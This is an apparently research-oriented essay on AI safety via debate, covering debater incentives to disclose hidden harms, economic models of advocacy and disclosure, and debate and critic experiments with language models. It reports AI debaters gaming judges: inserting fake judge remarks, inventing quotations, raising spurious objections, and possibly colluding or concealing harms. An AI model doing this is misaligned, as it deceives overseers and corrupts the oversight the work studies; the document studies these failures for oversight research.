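Graded scores would also discourage some honest inquiries that are unlikely to succeed. Say Bob is heading for a score of −0.2. If he uses his statements on an unlikely line of inquiry, he has one chance in ten of scoring 0.5 and will otherwise score −0.4. When only winning counts, the inquiry raises his chance of winning from zero to 10 per cent. Under graded scoring, it lowers his average score from −0.2 to −0.31, so he doesn't pursue it. One advantage of graded scoring is that a judge could give more points for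 a more serious harm.

Self-play may also make unusual objections more attractive. As Alice learns to answer complaints about the price, those complaints win Bob fewer votes, so he gives up less by looking elsewhere. In the first example, *c* would only have to fall from 0.01 to below 0.008. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on Bob trying the unusual objection and the judge finding it persuasive.

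### Paying opposed advocates to search

In version two, both plans use the additive, so *g* is zero and searching for the corrosion is not worthwhile, even if the search takes little effort and is likely to succeed.

Economists have studied how to pay people so that somebody looks for bad news. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known answer, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends its model. A decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B, but finding either takes effort that the decision-maker can't verify. The decision-maker chooses A if the searches find evidence only for A, chooses B if they find evidence only for B, and keeps the status quo if they find both or neither. Pay can depend only on the decision, because it is hard to write a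 contract that depends on the evidence.

It is hard to get one person to search for reasons on both sides. Suppose each search succeeds half the time, and the searcher earns a bonus whenever the decision-maker abandons the status quo. One search produces a change half the time. Two searches also produce a change half the time, because two successes cancel out, so the second search takes effort and earns nothing. Rewarding the status quo doesn't help either, since the searcher can get it by not searching. The solution is to hire two advocates and pay each a bonus only if his or her own side wins. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time, while an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of a little over four times the cost of a search is therefore enough to make both search.

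Part of this carries over well to debate training, where the reward also depends only on the judge's verdict. But Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker can raise the bonus until searching is worthwhile, while a developer can't make searching worthwhile by doubling the reward for a win. Bob loses wins by searching, so doubling the reward also doubles his loss. The developer would have to reduce the number of wins Bob loses by searching, for example by allowing longer reasoning, or make the harm count for more with the judge.

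The model also assumes that the advocates cannot forge or conceal what they find. Beniers and colleagues observe that because searching takes effort, agents look only for information they want to supply, so at equilibrium they have nothing to conceal. This describes Bob in version two fairly well. He had no reason to look at the pipes, so an inspector who searched his private reasoning for something he was hiding might find nothing.

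Letting the board reject both plans is not enough, because in this model neither advocate is normally paid when the board keeps the status quo. Evidence of corrosion would move the board from plan A to no plan, and Bob would earn nothing for it.

Beniers and colleagues model advocates who search in two stages. Suppose Alice finds good evidence for plan A in the first stage. Bob can then do no better than find equally good evidence for plan B, which would return the board to the status quo. If he gets no reward for that outcome, he stops looking. The argument that losing debaters look harder applies when one discovery could still win the debate. When a discovery could only force a draw that brings no reward, the losing debater gives up.

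To keep Bob searching, the decision-maker also has to pay him when the status quo is kept, which is expensive because he may then collect a reward without doing any work. Beniers and colleagues found a cheaper arrangement in which one advocate searches first and the other responds. If the first has found evidence, the second earns a reward for restoring the status quo. The drawback is a slower decision or less searching. Many European countries make their budgets in roughly this way, with a spending ministry making its case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Debate training with a proposer and a critic follows much the same order, and the critic wins by stopping the proposal.

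### Passing on what a debater knows

Finding a harm and reporting it can call for different incentives. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a single adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. As the difference of opinion grows, the adviser has more reason to gather information but passes on less of it. Making AI debaters more partisan might therefore lead them to search more and disclose less, although an opponent with the same information could report what a debater held back.

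*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker understands the parties' interests and knows which facts matter. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2011) restates the case with one seller, who knows a product's quality and wants to sell as much as possible. The seller can prove that the quality lies within some range, and can be vague but cannot lie.

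Suppose a supplier knows whether pipes will last 10, 20 or 40 years with its additive. If they will last 40 years, the supplier proves it. If the supplier doesn't prove that, the board can infer that the pipes will last only 10 or 20 years. A supplier whose pipes will last 20 years therefore proves it, so that the board doesn't assume 10, and the board can conclude that a supplier who proves nothing has the 10-year product. The board learns the truth without a rival, by assuming the worst about anything the supplier leaves out.

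This reasoning holds only if the board knows how long pipes might last and knows to ask, and if the supplier can prove good news, which is difficult for a new additive with a two-year record. A board that assumed the worst about every unproved long-term effect would reject every new product, including the safe ones.

Rivals can help a less sceptical board, one that believes only what somebody shows it. Everything then comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Gentzkow and Kamenica give this condition, which Milgrom and Roberts identified. Version one meets it, because Bob wants the board to know if the pipes will fail and Alice wants it to know if they will last. In version two neither debater cares either way. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out all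 the facts, though sufficiently opposed interests can reduce the need for prior knowledge and scepticism. Their parties also have the relevant facts from the start, so the result does not show that anyone will search for them.

Heifetz and colleagues then consider a buyer who has never thought of one aspect of quality, which is different from being uncertain about it. A board that is uncertain about corrosion can ask for evidence or treat silence as a bad sign, but one that has never thought of corrosion doesn't notice the silence. It assumes, without realising it, that the pipes will behave as pipes normally do.

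In their model, the seller mentions the unfamiliar aspect when the news is good, because the buyer will then buy more. When the news is bad, the seller doesn't mention that aspect, and the buyer buys too much. Even saying that the product might or might not harm pipes would be a mistake for the seller, because it would make the buyer think of pipes. For the same reason, Alice would be unwise to cite her two-year trial before anyone asks about corrosion.

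Li and Schipper, in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this with people. Some buyers knew that a product had two aspects and were uncertain about both. Others were uncertain about the first and did not know the second existed. As the theory predicts, sellers' information came out in full in the first group but not in the second. However, this was partly because some sellers naively mentioned the second aspect and confused the buyers, which is not the reason the theory gives. The experiment therefore supports the theory's overall prediction better than its explanation that sellers strategically keep quiet. It also suggests that a debater may need to use more words to explain a harm the judge has never considered.

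Neither the model nor the experiment has a rival seller. In version one, a rival would help, because Bob gains by making the board aware of corrosion. A judge's unawareness matters most when both debaters would rather not raise the subject, because an unaware judge can't ask about it or become suspicious when neither debater mentions it.

### Hidden costs that no competitor wants to reveal

A company may gain nothing by exposing a rival's fault, even if it doesn't share that fault. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, use the example of a hotel to explain why. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply, but guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival chain, Transparent, could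 charge $100, include the extras and warn travellers about Hilton.

Travellers who hear the warning still book at Hilton for $80, but they bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, which costs them about $10 in inconvenience. Their total cost is $90, compared with $100 at Transparent. The warning has helped the travellers, hurt Hilton and brought Transparent no business, so Transparent has no reason to give it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. In their model, hidden prices can persist when the share of customers who overlook the extras is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price a firm can charge for them. In the hotel example, that threshold is 10/20, or half the customers. Advertising is free in the model, and adding competitors doesn't change the result.

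A warning can reduce profits across the whole hotel industry, whereas two debaters share a fixed reward. But a version of the curse can still arise in a debate. Leaving the corrosion aside, say plan A is worth £10 million to the utility and plan B £9 million. Only plan A uses the additive, and a coating that costs £500,000 would protect the pipes completely. If Bob raises the corrosion, the board buys the coating and adopts plan A anyway, because it is still worth £9.5 million. Bob loses the debate even though he has saved the utility £50 million. Alice has no reason to mention the coating either, because she was already winning. So a harm can go unmentioned even when only one plan has it, if knowing about it lets the board fix that plan cheaply.

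In a footnote, Gabaix and Laibson also consider charges that customers can't avoid. Firms hide these too, as long as some customers are unsophisticated. But competition makes firms lower the advertised price by the full amount, so the hotel guest pays no more overall. At the water utility, by contrast, damage that nobody has foreseen doesn't lower the price of a plan.

### Keeping the rewards opposed

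The hotels show what can happen when competitors have something to lose together. Suppose that in version two the board may reject both plans. The debaters are evenly matched, and if Bob raises the corrosion there is a 60 per cent chance that the board rejects both. Otherwise it chooses between them as before. His incentive depends entirely on who earns what when the board rejects both plans:

| Reward if the board rejects both plans | Bob's average reward if he is silent | If he raises the corrosion |
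|---|---|---|
| Neither debater gets anything | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Each debater gets half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob gets 1 and Alice gets 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first rule gives both debaters a reason to hide the corrosion from the board, though it looks sensible because neither has produced an acceptable plan. A debater who was indifferent about disclosing it now loses by being honest. The second rule restores the strict opposition of the basic game, which removes the reason to hide the corrosion. Only the third rule gives a debater a reason to raise it.

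Irving and colleagues made a related argument against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply directly, so the debaters could agree on consistent but false statements. Debate relies on each debater wanting to point out what is wrong with the other's case, and a shared reward weakens that motive. Strict opposition also discourages collusion between debaters who can remember earlier debates. Two sellers in a market might both benefit by keeping quiet about each other's faults year after year. In a strictly opposed game, one debater gains only if the other loses, and Irving and colleagues note that repeating the game doesn't change the best way to play.

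Adding debaters may not reliably bring more harms to light. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several senders for whom it is costly to disclose information that the receiver can verify. Under some conditions, each sender has less reason to disclose when the others disclose more, and an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off. Debaters with tight word limits face a similar constraint, because raising one harm uses space they could give to another point. If five critics each expect another to cover the pipes, all five may write about the price instead.

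### Changing what is debated

The third rule in the table in effect makes Bob a critic of plan A. He wins whenever the board doesn't adopt it, whatever the board does instead. A second debate can then examine plan B, with Alice as the critic. In version two, the corrosion now helps the critic in both debates. By the utility's figures, it turns each plan from a gain of about £10 million into a loss of about £40 million, so the board should keep its present treatment if it believes the warning. The judge has twice as much to read, and the critics have a reason to exaggerate, but a proposer gains by showing that a warning is exaggerated.

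Comparing plan A with changing nothing can also reveal harms of changing nothing. If the present treatment is slowly damaging the pipes, Alice has a reason to say so when she defends plan A. A critic alone would have no reason to mention the damage, because it weakens the case for keeping that treatment.

Allowing a third plan also restores the gain. Plan C leaves out the additive and is worth £6 million. While nobody knows about the corrosion, plan C loses to plan A, so Bob has no reason to propose it. Once he knows, he can propose plan C, raise the corrosion and win. If Alice knows too, she will open with plan C. Corrosion may then never come up in the debate, but this time the omission does no harm, because nobody is proposing to use the additive.

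Under this remedy, if the debaters must state their answers at the same time, discovering the corrosion helps Bob only if he does so before committing to a plan. He also has to find a workable plan that avoids the harm, which makes the search less likely to be worth the effort. Letting him amend his plan after reading Alice's would help, though she would need the same right for the contest to be fair.

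A judge could instead reward the most useful true statement, regardless of which plan wins, as the 2018 game allows. Bob could then win by mentioning the corrosion even if both plans shared it, or if the board went on to fix plan A with a coating. But the judge would have to decide how useful a warning is, which is harder than choosing a plan, and may again favour the smell over the pipes. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debaters' behaviour near equilibrium depends on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with hearing flaws in one.

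Both critics and third plans help only if the alternative is free of the harm. If the utility has been adding the same dose of the same chemical for the past year, plan A is no worse for the pipes than changing nothing, and Bob again gains nothing by raising the corrosion. He would need to be able to propose a treatment that doesn't corrode the pipes, or the board would need to ask a wider question, such as whether its pipes will last.

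## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

An experimenter has to know the right answer to tell whether a debate helped. Most debate experiments therefore use questions with an answer key, such as mathematics problems with a reference answer or programming problems with a set of tests.

An answer key can reveal some omissions that nobody has listed. Suppose Alice solves a counting problem but forgets the case in which two of the numbers are equal, so her total is too low. Bob overlooks the same case, and the judge accepts her solution. Her total won't match the key, because the correct total includes that case. The experimenter then knows that the debate missed something, but doesn't know what it was.

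The same comparison would reveal the corrosion at the water utility only if somebody had already worked out which plan was better after accounting for pipe damage, and nobody has done that by the time the board meets. An experiment with an answer key can measure how often debaters miss things that the key's writers noticed.

Between 2022 and 2024, many experiments used multiple-choice questions about a long text that the judge could not read. According to Kenton and colleagues, the earliest, with short debates and human judges, did not make the judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had better results with skilled human debaters, but did not show that debate draws out everything the debaters know. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones arguing for opposite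 answers, without any debate training, and the results were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that debate training could make a judge more accurate. A debater in these experiments can leave out a decisive passage, much as Bob can leave out the corrosion, but the question tells both debaters what to look for, and the text contains the answer.

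### Training a critic on mathematics

In the Google DeepMind experiment, one Gemini model played both Alice the solver and Bob the critic before a weaker judge. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only for measurement. For comparison, they also trained Alice without a critic and, separately, with a reward based on the correct answers.

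| What earned Alice her reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Convincing the judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Giving the correct answer | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. This is a gain of only two percentage points, and the top figure comes from a single training run.

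The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake remarks from the judge or Bob. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Bob took part, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because, on a task with no answer key, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

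Bob's own behaviour is less reassuring. Under his default instructions, he was to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

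Pointing out a skipped step, which is a simple way of noticing an omission, convinced the judge. But a topic can be missing from a plan without leaving the kind of visible gap that a skipped step leaves between two lines of a solution.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. This could be a serious problem for a delayed harm, because Bob would have to explain the chemistry, say why he believes it and respond to Alice's two-year trial, all in 150 words.

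The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was given a chance to reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the ordinary judge.

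Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment that trained an open-weight Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. In that experiment too, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the researchers to restrict its reasoning artificially. Both experiments show why competition may not make Bob search. He can invent an objection without searching for a real one, and if the judge can't tell the difference, training will favour invented objections.

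Failing to see Alice's mistakes does not fully explain Bob's limited success. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues held Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

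The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, so a consideration that neither debater mentions could affect these results only by changing that answer. A solution that ignores an important case but still reaches the right number counts as a success. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the accuracy figures don't show whether Bob missed the flaw or saw it and failed to explain it.

### Does a stronger critic find more?

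If rivalry makes debaters look for errors, a critic under more pressure to win should expose more of them. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, tested this without training any models. For each question, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model scored every solution together with each of its critiques. The group imitated training Alice by choosing the solution that scored best, and training Bob by choosing the critique that lowered the score most.

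Across 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, adding an ordinary critique generally led to more accurate solutions than choosing them on the judge's opinion alone. Replacing the ordinary critique with a highly damaging one made almost no difference. Arcadia Alignment does not treat this as conclusive, since its method can't detect small benefits and the questions may have been too easy.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training the critic alongside Alice is essential. In their preliminary experiments, critics that were not trained with Alice did no better than having no critic. Both findings could be right because the methods differ. Choosing among 50 critiques can only surface an objection that one of them already contains, whereas training can gradually change which objections the critic produces. How much it changes them depends on how widely models explore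 during reinforcement learning.

The critics in Arcadia Alignment's test also had no private reasoning. They often announced a flaw to the judge, withdrew it and announced another before settling on a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Some of the critics' errors may therefore come from the lack of private reasoning.

### Wrong answers that the critic accepts

Most debate experiments report how often the judge was right, which doesn't show what the critic overlooked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose a side, which made its oversights easier to count. A proposer answered a question, and the critic, a second copy of the same model, read the answer and agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from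 ARC-AGI-2, in which the task is to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

When the critic agrees with a wrong answer, neither debater has told the judge that it is wrong. These cases are the nearest equivalent in the experiment to an unmentioned harm. The counts that Elasky and colleagues give for each model imply the following rates:

| Model playing both debaters | Task | Wrong answers the critic accepted | Did debate help the judge? |
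|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | No clear effect |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | No clear effect |

These critics had an easier job than Bob has at the water utility. Each had a definite answer to check, and the only issue, known in advance, was whether that answer was correct. They still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. Both debaters were the same model, so some of these misses are probably shared blind spots, but the experiment can't show how many a different model would have caught.

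Most errors on the puzzles came from what Elasky and colleagues call inheriting the proposer's frame. The critic or judge accepted the proposer's idea of the rule and checked the answer against it, instead of going back to the examples. A critic at the water utility could make the same mistake by checking only the topics Alice chose to discuss.

Inventing objections was a smaller problem. Critics wrongly rejected a correct answer in under 2 per cent of the puzzle debates and in 3 to 11 per cent of the programming debates. These models had no debate training, whereas Google DeepMind's Bob almost never conceded by the end of its training. Rewarding a critic for winning may make it object more often without making it better at finding real faults.

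A critic that recognised an error could help a great deal. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. In the Gemini puzzles, about 45 of the 120 answers were wrong. The judge accepted about 22 of them under consultancy and 10 with a critic. The critic had also accepted 10, so the judge did little to make up for what the critic missed.

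In one programming debate, the critic's argument helped the judge find a bug using a test that neither debater had run. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of linked points, with a given number of points and a given total, where the total is the sum of the sizes of all its branches. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program didn't reject requests for 3. Judging alone, the weaker model tried the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. After the critic explained what the smallest total had to be, the judge tested the program with a total of 3 and saw that it had gone wrong.

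Debate helped with only three of the five models. In those three cases, the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 14 to 16 points, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut one of the gains from 14 points to 7. Elasky and colleagues found that in all the successful cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

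Where debate failed, the judges did less checking after a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16 to 31 per cent with one. In one debate, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

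This explanation is uncertain because it rests on only five models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June rewrite of their account of the same research, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The stronger models also tended to have better critics, so the data can't clearly distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the benefit of debate shrank from 14 points to about 3, because the better judge could find more of the errors by itself.

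A single critique helped the judge nearly as much as a full debate with further rounds of argument. Together with the Google DeepMind results, this is good evidence that a critic can expose errors it can recognise, provided the judge can check them. It gives much less reason to think that arguing for longer helps a critic recognise more errors.

### Debates with assigned sides

Many experiments give one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did this with 100 questions about science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. In one debate, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Each debater gave three speeches of at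 most 100 words.

The study's five experiments with people involved 507 participants. Its main result comes from the 92 who each judged a question before and after reading one debate about it. The number who chose the true statement rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent). Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 51 to 49 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

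The people who read debates finished only modestly above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. They had also started lower than the other groups, which all began near 50 per cent, so part of their gain may reflect an unlucky start. But their changes of mind were not random, since nineteen moved from the false statement to the true one and only four moved the other way.

Results varied among model judges that had no beliefs planted in them beforehand. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts already. If that is right, debate should be good at conveying a warning about an unfamiliar harm, once a debater has thought of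 the harm.

This experiment could hardly have shown whether debaters would think of a harm unprompted, because everyone knows from the two statements what the dispute is about before the debate begins. It is as if the board had already asked whether the additive would corrode the pipes.

When debaters are assigned opposing sides, evidence about the disputed statement always helps one of them. This also rules out the case in which both plans share the additive and neither debater gains by saying so. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how debate performs as models become more capable, states that its simple form of debate assumes both debaters will really oppose each other and leaves problems with their incentives out of scope.

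Judges can sometimes supply what debaters leave out. In another experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups, where they could raise their own points. Their accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. They were not experts, though, and they still had only two statements to choose from. Judges with first-hand knowledge of the subject might have contributed more.

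### Faults missing from the answer key

An answer key can be wrong or incomplete. In the programming experiments, a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. If none of those tests used an input of zero, a program that failed only on zero would count as correct, and a critic that noticed the failure would be marked as making a false objection. A critic that searched more thoroughly than the test writers could therefore score lower.

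Elasky and colleagues also ran debates on BigCodeBench, another collection of programming tasks, and the arguments exposed places where the tests did not match the written instructions. They reviewed these mismatches and built a corrected version of the collection. The mismatches are the best sign in these experiments that debaters can raise something absent from the answer key. But the researchers discovered them as a side effect, and counting the ones that came up in debates could not show how many never did.

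Researchers usually try to avoid questions whose answer keys may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues, for example, rejected benchmarks with unreliable labels when choosing their main tasks, because a bad key makes it impossible to tell whether the judge improved. But a more reliable key also gives a critic fewer chances to discover a fault that nobody knew about.

A more detailed answer key would help with part of the problem. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers long solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can check whether a critic found the actual flaw or only guessed that something was wrong. A critic would still get no credit for a real flaw that the experts had overlooked.

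Another approach is to score the debate itself. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a model rates each side on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. The researchers use a debate only if both sides score at least 27 out of 30. None of these ratings measures whether the debaters covered what mattered. Alice and Bob could pass by arguing about water prices clearly, politely and with excellent evidence, while never mentioning the pipes. The responsiveness score might even favour this, since it is higher when each debater engages with what the other said.

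Having models cooperate instead of compete doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 per cent. But the process has to start from a disagreement, and there is none about the corrosion if both models have overlooked it.

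No debate study from 2026 appears to have scored debaters on considerations that nobody had listed beforehand. The reason is partly methodological. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains that when a question has no known answer, an experimenter can see that a debate changed the judge's mind but not whether the new opinion is better. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits they found carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could reveal a hidden assumption in a research proposal or an overlooked confounding factor in an experiment, but they have not tested this.

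Such a study could have debaters argue about real plans and specialists investigate every new concern that came up, with a laboratory test of the additive on old iron if necessary. The researchers could then count the true warnings that no person had thought of. To learn how many harms both debaters had missed, the researchers would need another way to find them.

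## How widely models search when trained by reward

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so researchers can ask it the same question many times and see how much its answers vary. Suppose that Bob's model, when told to attack plan A, mentions corrosion once in 100,000 attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt contains the argument, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is

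$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For *p* = 1/100,000, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one mentions corrosion |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008% |
| 512 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Training commonly uses eight attempts per question, so a model can be capable of making an argument that almost never appears in training. Suppose an argument is relevant in every debate and the model makes it in one of every 100,000 critiques on average. Over 10,000 debates with eight critiques each, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A single reward among 80,000 would do little to strengthen it.

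### Learning from a group of attempts

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a widely used training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training will encourage or discourage it:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward, *σ<sub>r</sub>* is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one critique in eight wins and the rest lose, the winner's advantage is about 2.6 and each loser's is about −0.4, so training makes the winning critique more likely.

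If all eight lose, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is most likely to happen on the hardest questions, so a model may learn nothing from the questions on which it most needs new ideas. If all eight of Bob's critiques fail because none mentions the pipes, GRPO gives him no training signal. Graded rewards, such as the shares of the judge's votes used at Google DeepMind, would rarely tie, but the differences would only reflect which complaints about price or smell won the most votes.

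A model can become more likely to make an argument it has never tried, because training changes weights that the model uses for many arguments. Winning a debate by pointing out one long-term harm might make Bob more inclined to look for others. But training can't reward the corrosion argument itself until he makes it. Bob could leave a winning reply untried without being as passive as the debater in Lechner and colleagues' ninth theorem, who always agreed with Alice.

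When Bob raises the corrosion, the judge may not believe him. Suppose he objects to the price in seven critiques and wins, then warns about the pipes in the eighth and loses because the board has never heard of the problem. The warning gets an advantage of about −2.6, so training makes it rarer. Because the reward depends on the verdict, this happens whether the warning was true or false. If a few such losses cut the argument's frequency from one attempt in 1,000 to one in 100,000, Bob will need a hundred times as many attempts to produce it again.

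### One attempt and many attempts

Most evidence about how widely models search comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Researchers report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 gives an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

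Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@64 is about 96 per cent. After training, it solves the first problem in 60 per cent of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 30 per cent, but its pass@64 has fallen to 50 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reward with the same models before that training, called base models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine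 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a collection of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model to 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and raising the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 helped only slightly.

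Yue and colleagues concluded that training by reward makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, the study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, on factual questions, trained models had a clear lead at up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. This suggests that training mostly made facts the models already held easier to recall.

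This is encouraging if the model finds the corrosion only slightly hard to recall. If it mentions the corrosion in one of every fifty critiques, a group of eight has a 15 per cent chance of including a mention, so debate training could soon make the argument common. If it mentions the corrosion in only one of every 100,000, training probably couldn't do that.

Pass@k may also understate how much a critic's search has narrowed. It counts a mathematics problem as solved whichever method the model uses, and would likewise count a debate as won whichever objection Bob raises. If Bob defeats every proposal by objecting to the smell, his pass@k is perfect even though he never tells the board about the pipes.

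### Longer and wider training

ProRL, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, replied that training can expand what a model can solve if it lasts long enough and covers tasks the base model has not already mastered. Its method included steps to keep the model exploring during thousands of rounds of training.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL's models with their base model on individual questions, with at least 1,024 attempts per question and sometimes more than 16,000. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. A few questions in each count could be there by chance, since a model can miss a solution it rarely finds.

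Results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, where linked points must have different colours, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, though the models from before and after training both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. An earlier ProRL model outperformed its starting model on three other kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested. But on a puzzle about counting legs, it solved 28 per cent of questions with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the starting model, and 30 per cent with 1,024 attempts, compared with 40 per cent. ProRL extended the model's reach in places but reduced it more overall.

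*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) resumed training ProRL's model from the point where its progress had stalled, after about 3,000 steps. The number of attempts per question was raised from 16 to 512, and the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. Better scores alone do not show that the model solved problems it could never have solved before, but the paper's analysis explains how training can eliminate good arguments that the model never tried.

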